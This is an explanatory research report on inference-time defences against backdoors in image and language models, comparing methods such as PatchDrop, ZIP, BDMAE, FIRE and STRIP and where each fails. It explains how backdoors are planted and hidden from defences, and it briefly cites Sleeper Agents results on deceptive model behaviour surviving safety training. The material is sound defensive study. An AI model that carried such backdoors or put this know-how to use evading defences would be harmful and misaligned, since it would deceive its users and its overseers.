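# Robust-inference defences against backdoor attacks: why they fit particular attacks and how adaptive defences might generalise

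## What is a robust-inference defence, and why has the field moved toward it?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model, either during training or by editing the model's weights. The model works normally unless an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, which makes it give the output the attacker chose. A robust-inference defence leaves the trained model in place and acts each time an input arrives, by altering the input, correcting the model's computation, or rejecting the input.

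An attacker can plant a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier by pasting a small square of pixels onto a few per cent of the training photographs and relabelling them "speed limit". The model still learns to read signs, but it also learns that the square means "speed limit", because every training photograph with the square had that label. Anyone who later sticks a matching square on a stop sign can make the model misread it. This is essentially BadNets, a 2017 attack that much of the later literature uses as its baseline. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, report that this method can give near-perfect attack success with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary images. Physical stickers are less reliable, since placement, viewpoint and image quality all affect them.

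Language models can carry backdoors too. *Safety at Scale* (Ma et al., 2025), a survey of safety research on large models, describes an attack called VPI, which makes a model respond as if the attacker had appended a hidden instruction to the user's prompt. Suppose the trigger is a company's name and the hidden instruction is to disparage the company. The model would answer a request for a recipe normally, but give a hostile review to a user who asks whether to buy the company's phone, even though nothing in that user's prompt looks odd.

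### Poisoned data and how researchers score attacks and defences

Most backdoors enter through poisoned data, meaning training examples the attacker has altered. If the attacker alters M of the N training examples, the poisoning rate is M/N. Rates of 1% and 5% are the most common in the literature, according to *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences.

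In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger and changes the label, as with the traffic signs above. A person who checks the photographs against their labels will see stop signs marked "speed limit". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker keeps the correct labels and subtly alters the images so that the model associates the trigger with the target class. This takes more work and often more knowledge of the model, but a reviewer who compares the images with their labels will find nothing wrong.

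Two measures describe the model. Write f for the model, T for the operation that adds the trigger, y for the correct answer and t for the attacker's target. Then, in the definitions that Abbasi and colleagues use:

- clean accuracy: CA = Pr[f(x) = y], over ordinary test inputs
- attack success rate: ASR = Pr[f(T(x)) = t], over the same inputs with the trigger added

ASR is inflated if the test includes images that already belong to the target class. On a balanced ten-class dataset, these make up a tenth of the images, so a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 10%. A low ASR also doesn't mean that the model classifies triggered inputs correctly. If a backdoor makes a model label a stop sign "speed limit" and a defence changes the label to "no entry", the attack has failed but the label is still wrong. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) therefore also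 measure poisoned accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly.

Two further metrics are used to evaluate detectors. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ordinary inputs that a detector wrongly flags. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require a cut-off score, but a deployed detector does, and the FPR at that cut-off is the one that affects its users.

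### The trigger families

A fixed patch is the same small pattern on every input. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested random patches of 2×2 pixels on 32×32 images and 9×9 pixels on 256×256 images, which cover about 0.4% and 0.1% of the image. A blended overlay is spread faintly over the whole image. The same experiments used random noise at a blending rate of 0.2 and a cartoon picture at a rate of 0.1, where each pixel is 90% original image and 10% cartoon.

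Some attacks warp the image instead of adding a pattern to it. WaNet, for example, applies geometric distortions too small for a person to notice, and the model learns to react to them. A defence cannot find this trigger by cutting out a suspicious region, because there is no such region.

Input-specific triggers differ from one image to the next. In the Input-Aware Dynamic attack, the attacker trains a second network to generate a new trigger for each image, and a training constraint stops a trigger made for one image from working on another. Another attack uses a technique from steganography to hide a short string of bits in each image as an invisible perturbation. Both attacks defeat any search for a single pattern that recurs across inputs.

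A semantic trigger is an ordinary part of the scene, such as a type of eyeglass frame or the colour of someone's clothes. (Yu and colleagues' Semantic Blended trigger is a cartoon overlay, so it isn't semantic in this sense.) Because a semantic trigger is legitimate content, a defence that erases it may erase information the model needs to answer correctly.

Text attacks have their own types of trigger. A word trigger is a word or phrase. BITE, one of the attacks in *Safety at Scale*, searches step by step for words it can insert that will become strongly associated with the target label. A syntax trigger is a sentence structure, such as an opening conditional clause, and a style trigger is a manner of writing, such as mock-biblical prose. Every word in a syntax or style trigger can be harmless on its own, so deleting words one at a time may not expose the trigger. Attackers can also scatter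 the parts of a trigger across a prompt, as the CBA attack does.

These families describe only the form of the trigger. An attacker can combine most of them with either dirty or clean labels, and Abbasi and colleagues treat trigger type and labelling as separate dimensions of an attack.

### Four points at which a defender can act

| Point of defence | What the defender needs | What the defender does |
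|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data | The training set, before training starts | Finds and removes poisoned examples |
| Robust training | The training set and control of the training run | Trains in a way that keeps the model from learning the trigger |
| Repairing a trained model | The weights, and usually some clean data | Prunes or fine-tunes the backdoor away |
| Acting at inference | The incoming input, sometimes also the model's internal activations or a second model | Removes the trigger's effect, or flags the input |

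Anti-Backdoor Learning is an example of robust training. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes it as using the training loss to isolate suspicious examples partway through training, then making the model unlearn them. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) presents a repair method. For each class, the method computes the smallest shift in the layer just before the classifier's final decision that would push every clean example into that class. Backdoor training tends to make the attacker's class unusually easy to reach, so an abnormally small shift identifies it. The method then fine-tunes the model to answer correctly even under that shift. It requires the model's weights and a small dataset from the same distribution as the training data.

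Researchers disagree on how many stages there are, which affects the counts later in this report. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, and *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on forecasting models, both use the four above. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) uses five, with a separate deployment stage before inference. Abad and colleagues use three (before, during and after training), so their post-training class includes both repair and inference-time work.

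Inference-time defences handle a triggered input in one of two ways. Some remove the trigger's effect and return an answer, either by purification, which changes the input to disable the trigger while preserving the content, or by correcting the computation inside the model. Others use input-level detection, which rejects inputs they judge to contain a trigger.

Rejecting a suspicious input is simpler than purifying it, but sometimes it is useless. Ahlers and colleagues point out that a car that meets a traffic sign with an adversarial sticker still has to read the sign. Yu and colleagues similarly object that detectors leave the trigger in flagged inputs, so later stages can't use them. But a purifier that doesn't know which inputs are poisoned has to process all of them, so any damage it does also affects honest users, whereas a detector doesn't alter the inputs it passes.

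Suppose an attack has an ASR of 98% and a detector catches 90% of triggered inputs. Out of 1,000 triggered inputs, the detector stops 900 and misses 100. If the misses are independent of whether the trigger works, 98 of those 100 succeed, and the attacker's success rate falls from 98% to 9.8%. Even without independence, the rate would be between 8% and 10%, because only 20 of the 1,000 triggers would have failed anyway, so at least 80 of the 100 misses succeed.

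How the 90% detection rate is spread across attacks matters much more. A detector that catches every input from nine attacks and none from a tenth also averages 90%, and an attacker who uses the tenth keeps the full 98% success rate. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a service in which one input in 10,000 carries a trigger also rejects more than 500 clean inputs for each triggered one it stops.

### The claim that defences are shifting toward inference

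Ma and colleagues write that backdoor defences are "shifting towards robust inference techniques" but "typically target specific attack patterns", which limits how well they generalise. They call for adaptive strategies and for tests on a broader range of datasets. Their criticism may not apply to the whole field.

The sentence applies only to a small part of the field. It closes a discussion of datasets for vision transformers, which are networks that cut an image into patches and process the patches as a sequence. The accompanying table lists five backdoor attacks on these models and two defences. Both defences date from 2023, and the survey classifies them as robust inference.

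One of them is PatchDrop, which randomly drops or shuffles an image's patches and relies on clean accuracy and attack success responding differently to the disturbance. The other is labelled Image Blocking. Subramanya and colleagues first showed that a transformer's attention maps can reveal where a trigger sits, and proposed masking that region at inference. Their later paper, which is the one in the table, built the neutralising step into training. The evidence for a shift is therefore two papers from a single year, which can't show a trend, and by the survey's own description one of them works partly in training.

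The other half of the claim has somewhat better support, even in this tiny sample. The survey describes PatchDrop as a counter to patch-based and blending-based attacks, two of the six or more families above. PatchDrop was tested on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and Image Blocking only on ImageNet.

In a wider count, Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. Nearly 60% were post-training and 33% in-training, while pre-training and hybrid methods were rare. The 60% figure does not by itself support the shift, because the post-training class includes both Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model before anyone uses it, and Scale-Up, which examines inputs as they arrive. The share of purely inference-time defences is therefore at most 60% and could be far lower.

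The review also sorts defences into online ones, which run while the system operates, and offline ones. The online label wouldn't isolate inference-time work either, because Abad and colleagues apply it to several in-training defences in their experiments. And a share pooled over eight years can't show whether the field has shifted. If anything, the reviewers would like the field to move the other way. They think the post-training majority reflects too much focus on defenders who react after the attack has succeeded, and they recommend more work on the earlier stages.

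The large-language-model table in *Safety at Scale* is the nearest thing to a count of inference-time work. It lists 16 backdoor defences: six for detection, four for removal, three for robust training and three for robust inference. The survey uses "robust inference" narrowly and lists detection separately, although it describes the detection methods as mostly looking for triggered inputs. Counting all six as inference-time defences would bring the total to nine, a majority, but that is generous because two of the six also involve fine-tuning. All three robust-inference entries date from 2024, but so do all four removal methods, so the dates don't suggest that robust inference is replacing removal.

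A shift toward inference is plausible, but these counts don't establish it. New inference-time methods keep appearing, including *Kill it with FIRE* in February 2026 and *SemPurify* in October. But *TimeGuard*, from May 2026, defends during training, and Iwahana and colleagues were still improving repair in late 2025.

### Why act at inference at all

The case for these defences starts with what the defender can access. A company that downloads a pre-trained model usually has no access to its training data, so it can't clean that data. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an online service can't inspect the result and has to use it as it is. Abad and colleagues give both situations as reasons why a defence tied to one stage before inference may be impractical. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) similarly argues that methods that stop short of full retraining may still need extra data,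 access to the model or trusted reference information, and that someone who can reach the model only through its prediction interface may have none of these.

A defender who downloads a model's weights can still try to repair it, and can also read or edit its activations while it runs, but one who rents a model can work only with its inputs and outputs. Yu and colleagues designed SemPurify for this more restricted case. It needs no model parameters, training data or knowledge of which inputs are poisoned, but it does need a separate image-tagging model that the attacker hasn't touched. Several of the language-model methods similarly need a clean reference model for comparison, and Ma and colleagues concede that one may not always be available.

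Another reason is that robust training often lowers accuracy and can add a lot of computation, enough that Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, call it impractical for large-scale use. Repair takes fewer resources, but Ahlers and colleagues note that defenders often lack the datasets or the computing power even for that.

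Another reason is that repair may not last. Min and colleagues tested whether repair removes a backdoor or only suppresses it. They took image classifiers that five repair methods had brought down to a very low ASR and trained them for five more passes over 1,000 images, most of them benign and a few with the trigger. The backdoor came back quickly across datasets, architectures and poisoning rates. For two of the strongest methods, one based on pruning (ANP) and one on fine-tuning (FST), ASR recovered to an average of about 82% and 85%. Models that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training. The few triggered images were evidently not enough to teach the trigger from scratch, so part of the original backdoor must have survived the repair.

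For this to work, an attacker needs a way to change the weights. That requirement is strong but not absurd, because firms fine-tune repaired models for their own tasks and someone may be able to slip poisoned examples into that data. Min and colleagues also built a version that leaves the repaired model unchanged and adds a faint perturbation, specific to each image, that makes the model behave as the retrained one would. An attacker can use this version with only queries to the repaired model, although learning to produce the perturbations uses a retrained copy. The same worry exists for language models. In the Sleeper Agents experiments, Hubinger and colleagues produced backdoored models whose deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training.

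This is weaker evidence for acting at inference than it seems. Min and colleagues found that one repair did hold, which was fine-tuning on real triggered images with their correct labels. Ordinary defenders don't have such images, but the result shows that durable repair is possible in principle, and the remedy the researchers propose is a better repair method. An inference-time defence leaves the backdoor in the weights at full strength, so it has to work again on every triggered input.

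It also has to run on every input, triggered or not. *ODPure* (2026) presents a purifier for object detectors, the models that locate and name things in a scene. The purifier takes about 15 seconds per image on a single graphics card, or about 5,760 images a day. That may suit an offline audit, one of the uses the paper suggests, but it is too slow for a moving car unless someone makes the image generator much faster. Ahlers and colleagues avoid most of the delay. Their method estimates the direction in which a trigger pushes the model's internal representation and subtracts it, which takes very little computation per image. But to estimate the direction, the defender needs some examples that already contain the trigger, or knowledge of how to add it.

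## How do defences that remove a trigger's effect work, and which triggers do they assume?

A defence that removes triggers without knowing what they look like needs some way to tell them from ordinary content. It might assume that a trigger is small, that it dominates the model's decision, that an image generator wouldn't redraw it, or that it always shifts the model's internal representation in the same direction. Each assumption holds for some trigger families but not others, and whether a defence works in tests mostly depends on whether its assumption holds.

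### Dropping and shuffling pieces of the image

Vision transformers commonly cut an image into a 14×14 grid of 196 square tiles. Papers call these tiles "patches", but the term is unrelated to patch triggers. The network turns each tile into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and then repeatedly updates each tile's numbers using information from all the others, which is called attention. Because every tile can draw on every other, the network can often recognise an object even when many tiles are missing.

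Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, built a defence on this tolerance. PatchDrop divides the image into a grid of tiles and deletes some at random. PatchShuffle keeps every tile but rearranges them at random. Both act before the network adds the position codes, so a shuffled tile gets the code for its new place.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TinyImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet). With the BadNets patch, dropping tiles reduced the attack success rate far more than clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, clean accuracy fell only slightly even with almost half the image gone, while the attack success rate fell sharply after a small part was dropped. Dropping did much less to overlay triggers such as ReFool, which blends in a faint reflection. When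 images with overlay triggers were shuffled, the attack kept working, while accuracy on clean images collapsed under shuffling. Doan and colleagues therefore use dropping against patch triggers and shuffling against blended ones.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose PatchDrop deletes 30% of 196 tiles, which is 59, and the trigger covers four tiles. The trigger survives whole only if all four are among the 137 tiles left:

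137/196 × 136/195 × 135/194 × 134/193 ≈ 0.24

The model sees a damaged trigger about three times in four. An overlay that covers every tile always keeps 70% of its area, and the ReFool results suggest that this is often enough for the trigger to work. A stop sign whose tiles are shuffled at random no longer looks like a stop sign, but each tile still contains its part of the overlay.

Doan and colleagues use these operations to flag inputs, not to repair them, so the finished defence is really a form of detection by prediction stability. It works as follows:

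1. Take a set of clean images, fewer than 1,000. Apply each operation to each image many times, and count how often the predicted label changes. Call the counts F_d for dropping and F_s for shuffling.
2. Set a threshold k_d at the 90th percentile of the clean F_d values, and a threshold k_s at the 10th percentile of the clean F_s values.
3. Do the same to each new input, and flag it if F_d > k_d or F_s < k_s.

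An input is suspicious if dropping tiles changes its label unusually often or shuffling them changes it unusually rarely. The defender doesn't need to know which kind of trigger to expect, but the rule assumes it is one of these two kinds. A trigger that still worked with some tiles missing but depended on their order would behave like an ordinary object and pass both tests.

The setting that worked best, an 8×8 grid with about 10% of the tiles dropped, was milder than the one in the calculation. Each trial drops six of the 64 tiles, so a trigger inside a single tile is dropped in only 9% of trials. The method therefore depends on repetition. Over 20 trials, the chance of dropping the trigger at least once is 86%.

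On a standard vision transformer with a BadNets backdoor, the detector caught 90% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, 95% on GTSRB and 96% on TinyImageNet. It wrongly flagged 0.5%, 1.2% and 35% of clean images, respectively. The paper's text reports a false positive rate below 3%, which is true for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but not for TinyImageNet. The thresholds don't explain the 35% rate, because they should flag at most about 20% of clean images if the calibration images resemble the test images. Against ReFool, the detector caught 84% to 91% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 4% to 17% of clean ones.

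The method also depends on the architecture. Convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier, slide small filters across the image and work less well when pieces of the image are missing. Against ReFool on TinyImageNet, detection fell to 12% for ResNet18 and 5% for BiT, both convolutional networks.

### Masking the region that drives the prediction

In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) try to find the trigger and cover it. A trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image, so it should be the region that most influences the model's answer.

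The defence runs the model once to get a predicted class. It then makes a heatmap for that class by multiplying the attention weights by their gradients, which measure how strongly each weight affects the class score. It puts a black square over the hottest point and runs the model again on the masked image, which doubles the inference time.

The test was fairly demanding. The attacker added 600 correctly labelled images to ImageNet, about 0.05% of the dataset, and none of them visibly contained the trigger. The results depended heavily on the architecture:

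| Model | Type | ASR before | ASR after | CA before | CA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| CaiT | Transformer | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3% | 74.2% |
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |

The defence raised the share of triggered images that ViT-Base classified correctly from 21% to 66%. On ResNet50, it lowered clean accuracy by ten percentage points and didn't stop the attack at all, because the heatmap was in the wrong place. The overlap between the black square and the trigger, where 1 is an exact match, was 0.47 for ViT-Base and 0.04 for ResNet50. Subramanya and colleagues attribute the failure to the architecture, because three different heatmap methods all failed on ResNet18.

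They also assumed that the defender roughly knows the trigger's size, and in the main experiments the black square was exactly that size, 30×30 pixels. But when they varied the square from 10×10 to 70×70, almost every size still did better than no defence. The method also needs a single hot spot, which an overlay may not produce. If an attacker pastes the same patch in two places, covering one may leave the other working.

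Februus, from 2020, applied a similar idea to convolutional networks. It finds the influential region with a heatmap, cuts it out, and fills the hole using an image generator (a generative adversarial network). Februus was designed for BadNets-style attacks, in which the trigger itself appears in the training data, and this may explain the apparent conflict with the ResNet results. Subramanya and colleagues used a hidden trigger that was absent from the training data, which they think makes it harder to locate.

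Even on patch triggers, Februus is sensitive to the choice of heatmap. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) re-tested it with two newer heatmap methods, which left attack success rates of 38% and 15% on GTSRB. On VGGFace2, a face-recognition dataset, clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to about 65%. Small details matter a lot in faces, so replacing the most informative region with generated content is likely to remove what identifies the person.

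SentiNet, also from 2020, detects "localized universal attacks", in which one small region can change the model's answer on many different images. Like Februus, it assumes a small, influential region, but it rejects suspicious inputs instead of repairing them.

An attacker can target that assumption. *PASTA* (2026) presents an attack on vision transformers that hides the trigger from both attention maps and people, and reports that the attack still works against defences made for transformers.

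### Degrading the image and rebuilding it

A defender can damage the whole image enough to break any trigger, without looking for it, and then repair the damage. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach in ZIP (Zero-shot Image Purification), which is designed for defenders who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs.

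ZIP first degrades the image, usually by blurring it, and then rebuilds it with a diffusion model. A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a realistic picture remains. ZIP has to guide this process because the model would otherwise produce a picture unrelated to the input.

Write the triggered image as x + p, where x is the original and p is the change made by the trigger. Let A be the blur, which replaces each block of pixels with its average, and let A† be the operation that enlarges the result to full size. Any image x then splits into two parts:

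x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x

where I leaves the image unchanged. The first part is the coarse content that survives the blur, and the second is the fine detail that the blur destroys. At each step, ZIP makes the coarse part of the picture match the blurred input and lets the diffusion model fill in the detail.

This protects the content, but it also protects part of the trigger. Shi and colleagues show that the basic version of their method outputs

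x + A†Ap + an error that affects only fine detail

The term A†Ap is the coarse part of the trigger, which remains after the blur. If the trigger is a checkerboard that makes alternate pixels slightly brighter and slightly darker, the changes in each 2×2 block average to zero, so the blur removes the trigger. But a uniform bright square that lines up with the blocks passes through unchanged.

The full method tries to deal with this by relying less on the blurred input in later steps and more on the diffusion model, which may replace what is left of the trigger. Shi and colleagues argue that the remainder is usually negligible because most triggers are faint or consist mainly of fine detail. But an attacker can choose a trigger that is neither faint nor mainly fine detail.

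The tests of ZIP covered two patch attacks and one overlay attack. Averaged over the three, ZIP cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.6% to 5.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.6% to 77.2%. Blurring alone left a clean accuracy of only 52.0%, so the rebuilding step added about 25 points. On the overlay attack, Blended, rebuilding raised clean accuracy from 55.9% to 72.6% but also raised the attack success rate from 3.0% to 7.8%.

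The strength of the blur controls the trade-off between destroying the trigger and preserving the content. These results are for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Size of averaged block | Blended: CA | Blended: ASR | BadNets: CA | BadNets: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 84.05% | 26.11% | 84.05% | 7.55% |
| 4×4 | 81.42% | 8.35% | 82.77% | 7.15% |
| 8×8 | 71.03% | 7.69% | 72.38% | 13.41% |

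A weak blur is enough to defend against BadNets but still lets a quarter of Blended attacks succeed. A strong blur lowers clean accuracy by more than ten points and barely improves the defence. Blended kept a success rate of 99.4% when ZIP removed colour instead of blurring, so the type of damage matters too.

Shi and colleagues' main results for Imagenette match the 2×2 setting for BadNets and the 4×4 setting for the other two attacks. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose the setting this way. That matters little here, because 4×4 works for all three attacks and lowers clean accuracy on BadNets by only about a point. But these are only three attacks, and a fourth might have a different best setting.

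### Finding the trigger, then rebuilding only that part

Blurring and regenerating a whole image does unnecessary damage if the trigger covers only a few pixels. Sun and colleagues proposed BDMAE to keep the clean regions intact. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network that can reconstruct an image from a quarter of its tiles. Since the trigger is unrelated to the rest of the image, the reconstruction shouldn't contain it.

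BDMAE hides random sets of tiles, reconstructs them, and gives each of the 196 tiles two scores. One measures how much the reconstructed tile differs from the original, which works best for large, complex triggers. The other measures how often hiding the tile coincides with a change in the predicted label, which works best for small ones. Both scores are noisy at first, so BDMAE refines them over ten rounds by hiding connected groups of suspicious tiles and checking whether the label changes. It then replaces the tiles with the highest scores and classifies the result. It needs only the model's predicted labels.

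BDMAE assumes a small trigger in several places. Its refinement favours connected tiles, and it raises its thresholds until the suspicious area is at most a quarter of the image. It works well on triggers that fit these assumptions. With the larger of two autoencoders, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.3% to 92.7%, and the model classified 91.1% of triggered images correctly. BDMAE also worked reasonably well against the Input-Aware attack, whose triggers differ between images but are still local shapes. On CIFAR-10, the smaller autoencoder cut that attack's success rate from 98.4% to 10.5%.

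BDMAE lowers accuracy on clean images much more on harder datasets. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 69.5%, and to 59.0% with the smaller autoencoder. The defended model was more accurate on triggered images (73.9%) than on clean ones (69.5%). This is probably because, when an image has no trigger, the tiles whose removal changes the label are the ones showing the object, so BDMAE replaces parts of the object.

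Two papers report very different results for BDMAE against Blended, but they use that name for triggers from different families. Shi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with an overlay that covered the whole image, and the attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time. Sun and colleagues tested it on a ten-class subset of ImageNet with a faint noise patch in the lower right corner, and BDMAE reduced the attack's success rate from 68.4% to between 14% and 17%. The second result therefore doesn't show that BDMAE handles overlays, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the defence focuses on local triggers. They suggest adding a ZIP-style transformation first, which would bring back the damage to clean content that BDMAE was meant to avoid.

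### What later tests of purification found

The original ZIP and BDMAE results date from 2023, and ZIP has done much worse in later tests. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers and colleagues) tested it against seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, for 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network. Poisoned accuracy, the share of triggered images classified correctly, ranged from 0.6% to 69.9%.

For BadNets on GTSRB, Shi and colleagues reported a poisoned accuracy of 96.0% with ZIP, whereas Ahlers and colleagues found 6.3%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 79.1% and 27.2%. The networks and training recipes differed, the triggers and ZIP's settings may have differed too, and Ahlers and colleagues were using ZIP as a baseline for their own method. The original results may still be correct, but they didn't carry over to a new set-up, even for an attack as simple as BadNets.

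The same experiments included ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads the edges. It scored higher than ZIP in 17 of the 21 combinations. It took 3 to 5 milliseconds per image, while ZIP, which runs a diffusion model on every input, took about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds on a high-end graphics card. ShrinkPad isn't a general solution either, since its poisoned accuracy against Blended on GTSRB was only 4.1%, but ZIP ought to outperform it given how much more computation it uses.

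*BadToken* (2025), which introduces an attack on models that take both images and text, also re-tests ZIP. ZIP weakened the attack somewhat, but the trigger patterns, especially the patches, largely survived purification. This fits the mathematics above, because ZIP preserves coarse content and a patch with large areas of uniform colour has a lot of it. *BDFirewall* (2025), which presents a competing purifier, attributes ZIP's failures to applying the same treatment to every trigger. Both papers' methods look better if ZIP is weak, but their diagnosis agrees with Shi and colleagues' own results for different blurs.

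### Correcting the model's computation

FIRE (Feature-space Inference-time REpair), Ahlers and colleagues' method, subtracts a trigger's direction inside the model. It relies on the idea that a trigger can look different on every image and still have much the same effect inside the network.

Let h(x) be the model's activations at some layer when it processes image x, and let T(x) be the same image with the trigger added. The trigger's effect on one image is h(T(x)) − h(x). Averaging over many images gives a direction b, and the repair subtracts it:

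h(x) → h(x) − b

The rest of the network then runs on the corrected activations. If the trigger shifts every image's activations by about the same amount in the same direction, the correction cancels the shift.

To test that assumption, Ahlers and colleagues gave themselves 100 pairs of images with and without the trigger and tried the repair at five depths in the network. In 10 of the 21 combinations, the best depth brought poisoned accuracy to within one percentage point of the model's clean accuracy. The worst case was the Input-Aware attack on GTSRB, where poisoned accuracy was 84.1% and clean accuracy was 97.5%.

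The best depth for correction depends on the attack. BadNets and Blended were usually easiest to correct early in the network, and Input-Aware at the last depth. For the warping attack WaNet on GTSRB, poisoned accuracy was 27% at the first depth, 96% at the third and 48% at the fifth. The best depth for a given attack was fairly stable across datasets and networks, which helps a defender who knows the attack.

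A real defender usually doesn't know the attack and has no such pairs, so the deployed version estimates the direction from what it has. It needs access to the model's activations, about 100 clean images, and a stream of inputs that a separate detector has already flagged. It combines two estimates with equal weight:

- the average activation of the flagged images minus that of the clean images
- the average activation of the flagged images minus that of the same images after blurring and changes of colour

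The second estimate assumes that such changes damage a trigger more than they damage real content. FIRE updates both with every flagged input. It tries the repair at each depth, starting with the earliest, and returns the first answer that differs from the model's original one.

FIRE performs poorly on the first few flagged images. Its first estimate is the difference between a single flagged image and the clean average, so subtracting it in full would move the image exactly to the clean average and erase whatever it showed. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, mean poisoned accuracy over the seven attacks was 21.8% for the first flagged image and 72.8% for the tenth. By the tenth, FIRE beat ZIP in all 21 combinations and ShrinkPad in 19. FIRE took about 11 to 27 milliseconds per image after a set-up of about a fifth of a second, and was roughly a hundred times faster than ZIP on the smaller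 network.

More data didn't always help. On GTSRB, poisoned accuracy fell between the first and tenth images for three of the seven attacks, including a drop from 71.2% to 61.9% for Input-Aware. For WaNet on GTSRB, poisoned accuracy was 96.1% when the repair used known pairs and the best depth, but the deployed version reached only 42.3% for the tenth image in the stream. A usable direction existed, but either ten examples weren't enough to find it or FIRE stopped at an early depth where the answer had changed to another wrong one.

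FIRE's reliance on a separate detector is a bigger limitation. FIRE isn't applied to triggered images that the detector misses. When the detector flags a clean image, FIRE searches for a depth at which it can change the model's answer, which was probably already right. Ahlers and colleagues tested streams in which 20% of the flagged images were clean, and mean poisoned accuracy for the tenth image fell only from 72.8% to 68.5%. That figure measures the harm to triggered images, but the results don't include accuracy on the wrongly flagged clean images, which is what an honest user would care about. FIRE also assumes one shared direction, and Ahlers and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor with several objectives may need several corrections.

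The table below sets out each method's assumptions and its main known weakness.

| Method | Trigger it assumes | Access it needs | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDrop | A small patch that fails when part of it is missing | Predictions, plus clean images to set the threshold | Has much less effect on overlays |
| PatchShuffle | An overlay that works with its tiles in any order | Predictions, plus clean images to set the threshold | Caught only 5% to 12% of ReFool inputs on two convolutional networks |
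| Attention-guided masking | One small region that dominates attention | The model's attention weights and gradients, and a rough trigger size | No benefit on ResNets, and no clear region to mask for an overlay |
| Februus | One small, influential region | The model's internals and an image generator suited to the data | Left 36% to 68% ASR on Input-Aware triggers on CIFAR-10 |
| SentiNet | One small region that works on many images | The model's internals | Overlays and warps fall outside its design, and it gives no answer for rejected inputs |
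| ZIP | Fine detail that blurring destroys | Inputs and predictions, plus a pre-trained diffusion model | Poisoned accuracy of 0.6% to 69.9% in the 2026 re-test |
| BDMAE | A visible local trigger on at most a quarter of the image | Predicted labels, plus a pre-trained masked autoencoder | 99.9% ASR on a full-image overlay |
| FIRE | A shift in a shared direction at some depth | Activations, about 100 clean images and a stream of flagged inputs | Poor on the first inputs, and no help when the detector misses the trigger |

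## How do defences that flag triggered inputs work, and which behaviour do they assume?

The separate detector that FIRE relies on can serve as a defence by itself. Such a detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold.

Purifiers mostly rely on a trigger's appearance, such as its size or fine detail, while detectors more often rely on how a backdoored model behaves when a trigger is present. Triggers that look very different may cause similar behaviour, so one detector might cover several trigger families. But an attacker who poisons the training data influences the model's behaviour as well as the trigger's appearance.

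### Overlaying other images

An ordinary BadNets trigger works on any image, so the same sticker can turn a stop sign, a yield sign or a parking sign into "speed limit". Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, used this strength against the attacker. If a trigger overrides whatever image it is on, it should keep working when the defender lays another image on top. STRIP works as follows:

1. Blend the input with N clean images chosen at random (100 in the main experiments).
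2. Run the model on each blend and record the probability it gives to each class.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction, which measures how unsure the model is, and average over the blends.
4. Flag the input if the average is below a threshold.

If the model gives the M classes probabilities y₁ to y_M for blend n, the entropy in bits is

H_n = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i

and the score is the average, H = (1/N) Σ H_n. Take a model with three classes. If the trigger still controls the answer, the probabilities for a blend might be (0.98, 0.01, 0.01):

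0.98 × 0.029 + 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.16 bits

A clean stop sign under a faint yield sign is ambiguous, and the probabilities might be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2):

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49 bits

The score measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether its answer changes between blends. Suppose the model labels three blends "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", each with 98% confidence. The average is only 0.16 bits, so the input looks triggered even though the answer changed every time. STRIP therefore also depends on the model being unsure about blends made from clean inputs. The model is less unsure when the images are simple. Clean images averaged only about 0.2 bits on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, compared with about 1 bit on CIFAR-10.

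The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, by fitting a normal distribution to their scores and choosing a false positive rate. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A 1% false positive rate therefore gives a threshold of about 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27, close to the 0.28 that Gao and colleagues used. The defender needs the model's class probabilities and some clean images, but not access to its internals.

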